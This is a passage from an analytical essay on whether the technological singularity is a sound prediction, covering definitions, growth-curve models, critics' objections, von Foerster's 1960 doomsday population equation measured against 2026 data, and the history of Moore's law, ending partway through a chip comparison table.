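# The technological singularity: sound prediction or flattering myth?

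## What the singularity means and what its critics object to

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that life afterwards cannot continue as before, or that nobody can foresee what it will be like. Most versions put artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre. In these, machines match human minds and then far surpass them in nearly all intellectual work, which is called superintelligence. In other versions, people enhance their own brains or merge them with computers. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway machine intelligence in 1965, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge named the event, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous by predicting dates for it. Supporters think that accelerating technology makes some such event likely. Critics object that the prediction extrapolates badly from past trends and flatters its believers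 by giving them a decisive role in history.

The word predates Vinge's use of it. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in human life. He wrote that the acceleration gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This is thin evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam paraphrases the conversation, gives no date for it and does not say which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described his first draft as hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

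On the next page of the memoir, Ulam compares von Neumann's method of forecasting to analytic continuation, a way of extending a function beyond the region where it is first defined. The method worked very well for the course of the Second World War, but after the war it led von Neumann to expect another calamity almost at once, and none came.

### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most of them into three groups. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who expects an intelligence explosion, had already separated the same three and given each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

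One meaning of the singularity is accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology helps to build more technology, so future change will be greater than the recent past suggests. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. Anyone can test these claims today, without waiting for a superhuman machine, by checking whether long series of measurements, such as the cost of a calculation, show steady or accelerating progress. For the strong version, they can also check whether technology crosses thresholds on schedule.

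Another sense is the prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon and credits to Vinge. Minds smarter than ours would produce a future different in kind from anything before. On the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as a superior mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only a player of its strength could predict. The example also counts against the strong version, since a weak player who could not predict the machine's next move could still have sensibly bet that it would win. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, made a weaker claim, describing a place where the rules change profoundly and the far side is harder to know, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". This sense of the singularity offers almost nothing to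 observe in advance, but afterwards forecasting methods that used to work should start to fail.

The remaining sense is the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better successor and intelligence rises faster and faster. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. Signs of an intelligence explosion would be AI systems doing a growing share of the work of designing AI, and less and less time between equal gains. Faster gains are much stronger evidence if the number of researchers and computers has stayed roughly fixed, because a company can also speed up progress by spending more.

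Yudkowsky complains that people mix these ideas together. Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's rate of chip improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the horizon claim by predicting at all and the explosion claim by assuming that the old pace continues.

Acceleration, superintelligence and a break in history do not have to occur together. In a model that Sandberg sets out, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y(t) = a + bt*. The machines pass the narrow human range without any acceleration, which surprises observers who paid little attention to differences among unintelligent machines. Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the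 break in history, because the next step need matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity did. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad writes that a singularity hypothesis needs three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Evidence that growth will accelerate is not enough to show that it will cause such a discontinuity.

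The most common substitution is to use evidence about chips in place of evidence about intelligence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a rise of about 33 million times, but exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on a set of problems that included chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This makes it hard to infer growth in intelligence from growth in hardware, although the study dates from 2022 and the result depends a good deal on how performance is measured. On the usual chess rating scale, for instance, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

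### Three shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about which curve progress follows. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage each period, so the doubling time stays constant. Money growing at 1 per cent a year, for example, doubles about every 70 years. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

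Sandberg discusses a single equation that covers the first two shapes. If knowledge *X* grows at the rate *X′ = gX^φ*, then φ = 1 gives exponential growth, any φ above 1 makes *X* infinite in finite time, and any φ below 1 gives slower than exponential growth. For the logistic curve he uses *X′ = r(K − X)X*, where *K* is the ceiling. While *X* is small, *K − X* barely changes and growth is practically exponential. As *X* nears *K*, *K − X* shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

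All three quantities in the table below start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years. The logistic starts growing at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic value is 100 divided by the number of years left until year 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 64 | 60 | 2.5 |
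| 80 | 256 | 204 | 5 |
| 99 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 120 | 4,096 | 804 | none |

For forty years the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 2 per cent, which is smaller than the error in most historical data. An observer in year 40 could not tell which curve growth was following. She could not estimate the ceiling either, because raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would change the year-40 figure only from 15.8 to 16.0. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay exponential, and a logistic fit, however good, is little help in predicting where growth will stop.

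The hyperbolic column looks the least impressive for most of the century. Its doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and it overtakes the exponential only about five weeks before year 100. That date is built into its formula, whereas the formulas for the other two curves contain no such date. A forecaster who uses an exponential trend to date the singularity has to choose a threshold, such as enough computing to match a brain, and a different threshold gives a different year.

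In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially over time, as hyperbolic growth would require. A reader's comment signed by Paul Christiano disputes the second point, noting that population growth rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, which cut the doubling time from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano agrees that such a rise has to end somewhere. Sandberg similarly argues that a model that runs to infinity can fit the present and the near future well but stop applying before the date when it becomes infinite. On that reading, the infinity marks a change to a different pattern of growth, which the formula cannot predict.

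### What the critics claim

The critics are a mixed company, but most of what they object to comes down to four claims, and evidence can bear on each.

Critics first object that advocates extend trends too far. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an early example. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann discusses brain–computer interfaces, which carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts projected that they would reach the speed of speech by 2020, but Nordmann says this ignored the great concentration a user needs to send each bit. Critics who prefer S-curves can make the same mistake. In the early 2000s, Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, fitted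 one to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising. Comparing dated forecasts with what happened would test both sides.

Critics also claim that advocates exaggerate their own place in history. Vinge's talk quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought it might be no overstatement that the most crucial place and time since the big bang "could be here and now". Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, compares the hope for a singularity to the Rapture of fundamentalist Christianity, in which believers pass straight into immortality, also in the near future. The resemblance proves little by itself, but one can check whether change really is faster now than in earlier periods, and whether earlier generations were just as sure that the turning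 point would come in their own lifetimes.

Critics also say that social and ethical change is gradual and that the forecasts leave it out. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn't Going to Happen* describes a believer who expected potato chips to bring sublime ecstasy after the singularity. The article objects that such a future offers better versions of present pleasures but no idea of how society might change. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* blames bad forecasts partly on forgetting "the glacial slowness of societal change". This objection about slowness is factual, since one can measure how long people and institutions take to absorb an invention. Nordmann's objection is more about attention, as he thinks that dreams of transformation draw public debate away from moral problems that technology is already causing.

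Finally, critics argue that computing power is a poor guide to human flourishing, meaning lives that go well in health, life satisfaction, freedom and fair treatment. Nordmann compares his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, says he has seen mainly reproductive medicine and faster computers. One family's experience cannot show how fast technology as a whole has advanced, but it suggests that a fair test would compare the growth of computing with measures of how people live.

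These claims support different conclusions. If believers have extrapolated the trends wrongly, the singularity may come late or never. If computing is a poor guide to flourishing, the singularity could arrive on time and still leave people no healthier or freer. Even where the charge of self-importance is fair, it explains why people believe in the singularity but not whether they are right.

### The case in favour

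Supporters' case does not depend on anything becoming infinite. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, a critic, notes that technical progress in digital communications jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent. He grants that a few years of such growth more generally would make most current economic calculations irrelevant. At 70 per cent a year, a quantity grows about fourteenfold in five years, compared with an increase of about a quarter at 4.5 per cent.

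They can also argue from history that assuming a steady pace of change is itself a forecast, and one that has failed before. Nordmann himself describes the chart of human productivity that singularity writers like to use, which is almost flat until about 1750 and then nearly vertical. He attributes the rise to capitalism and denies that the line measures technology. But whatever the cause, a forecaster in 1700 who assumed that the next three centuries would resemble the last three would have been very wrong.

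The S-curve weakens this case less than critics tend to suppose. Everyone agrees that growth meets limits, and according to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil says that he and Modis differ only over how long the curves will take to level off. We can know that a limit exists without knowing how high it is. Suppose that everything supporters care about happens once the quantity in the table reaches 200. The exponential gets there in year 76 and the logistic in year 80. If the limits of machine intelligence lie far above the human level, growth can follow a logistic curve and level off only after the whole transformation has happened.

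The case for a singularity includes a proposed mechanism as well as a trend line. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three loops in which AI could speed up its own improvement: better software, better chip technology and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If it is too weak by itself, the other two could add to it. These loops could produce an intelligence explosion, but only if they are strong enough. Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and named signs that would count against it, including the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware that grows more slowly than chip capacity.

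A belief can flatter the people who hold it and still be true. A doctor who thinks that vaccination has saved millions of lives holds a view that flatters her profession, but we can check it by counting deaths. Motives are also easy to find on every side of the singularity argument. Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

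Motive matters more when the evidence is what believers expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on polls of experts when he wrote in 2014 that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that 31 per cent of those approached answered the more recent survey, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

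## Von Foerster's equation and the date it gave, 13 November 2026

Henry Adams put dates on a singularity decades before anyone used the word in that sense. He first stated the "law of acceleration" behind his coal forecast in 1904, and Fisher and Severini report that he later extended it to "Thought" itself, which he believed to advance as regularly as a body under the laws of motion. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years and ended in 1900, an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four would follow, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasts 400 years instead, the limit comes around 2025. Both years have passed, and technology is still improving at a finite rate. Adams had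 no measurements of how long a phase lasted, and adding a century to the mechanical phase moved the limit by slightly more than a century.

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. On that curve, the population becomes infinite in late 2026. The singularity they predicted concerned population, not machines, but theirs is a rare hyperbolic forecast with published data, a stated margin of error and a date that has now passed.

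### Where the infinity comes from

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth per fly falls as the flies multiply, and their numbers level off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, and so can cooperate until the whole species is almost a single player in a game against nature. They reasoned that a bigger team may play better, so they made growth per person rise with the number of people.

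Suppose that growth per person is proportional to the population *N*. Total growth is then proportional to the square of the population, *dN/dt = cN²*. One factor of *N* is there because more people have more children, the other because each person's prospects improve as the population grows. Dividing both sides by *N²* shows that the reciprocal, 1/*N*, falls by the same amount *c* every year. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date. If that date is *T*, then 1/*N* = *c*(*T* − *t*), and so

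*N = C/(T − t)*, with *C* = 1/*c*.

The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*. *N* doubles whenever *T* − *t* halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left.

Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted the more general form *N = K/(T − t)^k* and estimated all three constants from the data, rather than assuming that growth was proportional to the square of the population. They got *T* = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, *K* = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion, and *k* = 0.990, give or take 0.009. Since *k* is so close to 1, the simple version is almost exact, and the annual growth rate rose by roughly half a percentage point with each extra billion people. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average, which is impressive for numbers that reach back to the Roman Empire.

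The margin on *T*, May 2021 to May 2032, covers only uncertainty about the constants, on the assumption that the formula is right. The constants may also be less certain than this margin implies. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday around 2100, with *k* = 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with the population evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human, *N* = 1, about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning that far back, so they knew the formula did not hold for the distant past.

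In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that early growth was exponential and that the hyperbolic pattern began only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. If he is right, population growth did not follow the 1960 forecast's curve for most of the "two millennia" on which the forecast was based.

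### The record from 1960 to 2026

At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained until the date in the equation. That number raised to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The table shows the same calculation for later years, beside rounded United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Years left | Growth the formula requires, per year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
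|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 1.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 56.9 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 46.9 | 2.1% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 36.9 | 2.7% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 3.7% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 14% | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast did well for thirty years, and when it erred, it underestimated the population. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast took longer to fail than he expected. Ámbito's *Una ecuación matemática anticipó el fin del mundo para noviembre de 2026* (2026) reports that the formula beat many professional demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

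The historian Alan MacEachern puts the turning point around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. The two accounts differ only slightly, because the lines for actual and predicted population cross at about that time.

The acceleration had stopped much earlier. The population grew by about 23 per cent during the 1960s, against the 17 per cent the formula predicted, but by only about 20 per cent during the 1980s, against a predicted 27. Annual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and never came near the 3.7 per cent predicted for 2000. Because the population was already above the curve at the start of the 1960s and rose further above it during that decade, the total stayed close to the curve for some two decades after growth had stopped speeding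 up. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought that the formula still held.

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the world's population as about 8.3 billion by October 2026. The forecast is wrong even allowing for its stated margin, because if *T* were May 2032, the formula would still require more than 30 billion people now.

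The main reason is that people have fewer children. Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) quotes MacEachern as writing that the global birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

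Growth could not have kept accelerating even if families had not become smaller. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, above all among children (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Tiroler Tageszeitung). Once few children die, further falls in child mortality can add little growth. Demographers also pointed out that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time is half the time left until 13 November 2026, so it falls below nine months in May 2025. The formula would require unrealistically large families long before then.

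### How serious the authors were

The exact day, von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the science does not support a particular day when the error is five and a half years either way.

The infinity was probably not meant literally either. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in it and wanted an attention-getting illustration of where accelerating growth leads. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). He describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model is hopeless for a population that can regulate itself. This is a friend's recollection many years later, and the lesson about fixed models suits the theories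 that von Foerster became known for afterwards. But the magazine's report from the time supports Rocha's claim that von Foerster did not expect doomsday.

His conduct in the argument that followed is harder to interpret. Readers wrote to *Science* calling the paper ridiculous and absurd, and its authors defended the calculations. MacEachern, who went through his archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster wrote the replies alone and never broke character. He had trained as a magician before he became a physicist. He once sent the journal a withering rebuttal of a letter he took for criticism, learned at the last moment that its author had been joking, and hurried to revise his answer.

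In 1962 the three authors published another piece in *Science*, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is what follows if a trend continues, whereas a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The doomsday paper's subtitle is a projection, since it includes the words "if it grows as it has grown". But the authors also wrote in the paper that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, which sounds like a forecast. They also had "considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. DeGeurin judges that this second claim was right, because human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed.

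The call for fewer births seems to be the part they meant seriously. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and he and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. That would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. They listed legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and space travel among ideas that others had put forward, and regretted that no return permit could be given for space travel. MacEachern found nothing in von Foerster's writings, published or private, that favours coercion. When a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that women like her had no real choice about having children, he answered that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had.

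People have since made almost exactly the cut in births that the paper called for. The population is still growing because death rates fell too and because earlier growth left the world with many young adults. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the equation but a harsh one of the paper, which ends by urging people to do so. Von Foerster and his co-authors did underestimate how readily people would choose smaller families. They expected a control mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to establish, whereas Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children.

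### The feedback between people and ideas

Falling births explain why the curve bent, but not why growth had accelerated for so long. Ediev thinks the fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, which helps people survive, and the population grows further.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Its first assumption, taken from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history people had children until there was only just enough food for everyone, so the level of technology determined how many people the land could support. If farmers learned to get more from a field, the population grew until income per person fell back to its earlier level. The second assumption is that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone else can copy for free. Twice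 as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and technology improves at twice the rate. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives an explanation for von Foerster's square law.

Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut several populations off from one another, and for some ten thousand years they could not share ideas. If more people means faster progress, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology. By about 1500 the regions ranked as the model predicts, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is suggestive, but there are only a few regions to compare, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could domesticate.

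The blogger Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), applies the same reasoning to the world economy. He plots how long the economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times shrink along a nearly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, but they stop shrinking around 1960. Alexander's explanation is that wealth stopped driving population growth. More wealth used to mean more food, which meant more people and therefore more inventors. In the twentieth century, people became richer but had fewer children. Machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but they could not replace those people as inventors.

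Britain offers a small check on this. On Alexander's reading, growth there roughly followed a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850. Before that, repeated plagues kept the population from growing with the economy, and afterwards families became smaller. Growth followed the curve only while greater wealth led to a larger population, although Alexander admits that the pattern is less clear in the British data than in the world data.

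A commenter points out that Alexander's main graph measures time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. When the commenter replaced 2020 with 2050 or 2100, a straight line passed fairly close to the last points as well, and much of the break disappeared. A reply links to a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who supplied most of the post's ideas. It plots growth against the size of the economy, so it needs no end date, and it shows the same pattern. The date of 1960 is also too precise for population, which grew faster than von Foerster's curve for most of the following decade. It is much less doubtful that the acceleration ended sometime in the later twentieth century.

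Alexander then argues that AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If money can buy AI systems that do research, wealth can add researchers without population growth. More research makes the economy grow faster, which pays for more AI, and hyperbolic growth resumes until it meets another bottleneck. The systems would only need to be able to do research and be cheap enough to multiply; they would not need to be much smarter than people. The same feedback is central to the case for self-improving AI. Alexander labels this part of his essay very speculative.

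Alexander observes that a rising share of people have become researchers since 1960, yet growth has not sped up. He attributes this to the easy discoveries running out. If each new idea takes more work than the last, an economy needs more and more researchers just to keep growing at the same rate. AI would then restore the acceleration only if the number of artificial researchers grew faster than the difficulty of the problems. The simplest form of Kremer's model leaves out this rising difficulty, because in it a given number of people improves technology at the same percentage rate however much is already known.

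### What follows for other forecasts

The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in 2026, thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistakenly treated a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that Birchenall extends the warning to AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. He also mocks the opposite error by calculating that, if Japan's current population decline were a universal law, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108.

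His warning is a reason to ask what keeps a trend going, but it does not show that AI progress will slow down. Von Foerster's curve depended on people having larger families as living conditions improved. Progress in AI depends on other things, such as chips, electricity, money and new ideas. Any of these could run short, but we can't predict when from birth rates.

Most forecasts of machine intelligence also assume less than von Foerster's did, so the failure of his 2026 date does not refute them. His forecast required population growth to accelerate without limit, which was biologically impossible regardless of the data, whereas most of these forecasts need a trend to last only until it crosses some threshold.

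The population example suggests checking predictions of acceleration against the growth rate as well as the total. In 1990 the total still seemed to fit von Foerster's equation, although the growth rate had been too low for about a decade.

Although there was no singularity, the number of people on Earth rose from 3 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion in 2026, a larger increase than in all of earlier history. A forecast about AI could likewise be wrong about runaway growth but right that the world will change a great deal.

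## Moore's law from 1965 to 2026

Forecasters who put a date on machine intelligence usually start from computer chips, and many of their dates come from Moore's law. This is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about two years since 1975. People also use the name for gains in speed, cost and energy use, several of which slowed down while the number of components kept rising. Markoff (2016), a technology reporter, went too far in writing that the notion of the singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law", because machines could in principle design better machines whatever happened to chips.

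### What Moore forecast in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on each chip to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a flaw that ruins the whole chip more likely.

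Suppose that every chip costs a dollar to make and that each component has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that ruins the chip. With 10 components, 90 per cent of the chips work, and each component on a working chip costs 11 cents. With 100 components, only 37 per cent of the chips work, but the cost per component falls to 2.7 cents. With 300, 5 per cent work and the cost rises to 6.8 cents. The cheapest design has about 100 components. If engineers halve the rate of flaws, the cheapest design has about 200 components, and each component costs half as much.

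Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason it would not keep doing so for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Computer History Museum's *1965* traces the forecast to a line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964. According to Mollick (2006), the last point was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released.

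Five data points are very weak evidence for a thousandfold extrapolation, but Moore also looked for obstacles. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch at the precision manufacturers already achieved, and he argued that neither flaws nor heat would prevent such a chip from working. Von Foerster's equation included no comparable check on how fast people could reproduce.

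The forecast for 1975 was quite accurate. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the growth in components per chip since 1959, a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mostly designs that left less empty space between components. But designers had nearly run out of empty space, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. On his figures, larger chips and finer lines alone would double the count about every 21 months. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

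Moore was right about the new two-year interval, partly by luck. He expected one last gain from clever design through the charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip that wasted almost no space. These memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so growth slowed almost at once. Mollick points out that chips ended up with fewer components than Moore had predicted.

Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed. The 1965 version was about cost, the 1975 version was about technology, and by the early 1980s people applied it mainly to memory chips. He also found that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible and could find none in those years. Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in 1977 without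 explaining the gap, so growth looked smoother than it had been. Mollick's criticism is fair for the early decades but weaker after 1975, because Moore announced the two-year interval in advance and then did not change it.

### Counting the doublings

Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell, the leading AI chip of 2025, has 208 billion, about 90 million times as many. That is 26.4 doublings in 54 years, or one every 24 to 25 months. Nvidia says that Rubin, Blackwell's successor in 2026, has 336 billion transistors, which leaves the interval almost unchanged.

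Many publications quote 18 months instead, as Mollick notes, usually as the time chip performance takes to double. Over 54 years, doubling the transistor count every 18 months would have produced a chip with 158 trillion transistors, about 760 times as many as Blackwell has.

Growth in the transistor count also overstates how much more densely engineers can pack transistors. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres, whereas Blackwell's two joined pieces of silicon total roughly 1,600. About seven of the 26 doublings came from using more silicon. The other 19 came from higher density, which doubled only about every 2.8 years. A company can easily beat the trend by using still more silicon. Cerebras, an American chip maker, sells a processor the size of a dinner plate with 4 trillion transistors.

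### Why the trend lasted

For decades, smaller transistors were better in almost every way. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, four transistors fit in the space of one. Each switches about twice as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so the same area of silicon does about eight times as much switching without getting hotter.

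Chip makers also turned the forecast into a plan. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers at the same time. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation would need and when, so suppliers could invest years ahead and expect customers to be ready. The Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that Moore's statement of the trend became a goal for the industry. Mollick adds that foreign competition helped to keep up the pace from the late 1970s. This makes Moore's law weaker evidence that technology accelerates by itself. However, a shared goal cannot produce whatever rate the industry likes, since the annual doubling of the 1960s ended when designers ran out of empty space on the chip.

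Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Over the period they studied, 1971 to 2014, the effort needed to double chip density therefore doubled about every ten years. If output is proportional to effort, a research force the size of the one in 1971 would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieves in two.

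Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to an earlier version of the study, which found a 25-fold increase in the number of researchers needed to double chip density. It argues that this is hardly surprising, since chips were by then about 32 million times as dense as in 1970. This is a reasonable point about productivity, because each researcher now adds vastly more transistors than before. But exponential growth requires doublings, and each researcher contributes far fewer of those. Supporters of the singularity can still take some comfort from the study, because the trend continued for four decades despite steeply diminishing returns, although it did so only because companies kept increasing the effort.

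### Five trends under one name

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, was the first of the trends to stall. The 4004 ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second. In 2004 Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion, about 12 doublings in 33 years, and the company cancelled a planned version at 4 billion. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 billion, less than one further doubling. AI chips run at only about 2 billion.

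The cause was the end of Dennard's rule, usually called the end of Dennard scaling, in the mid-2000s. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Without lower voltages, packing in more transistors and running them faster would overheat the chip. Manufacturers instead used the additional transistors to put several processors side by side, which helps only with work that can be divided into parts. This suited neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, because their work divides very well. Moore had already called parallel processing "an ultimate solution" in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*.

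The energy efficiency of computing kept improving, but more slowly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites Koomey's law, which states that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. Jonathan Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two and a half years after 2000.

Two of Nvidia's AI chips show how far the trends have separated.

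| Measure | A100 (2020) | B200, a Blackwell chip (2025) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54 billion | 208 billion | 3.8 times |
| Area of silicon | 826 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 1.9 times |
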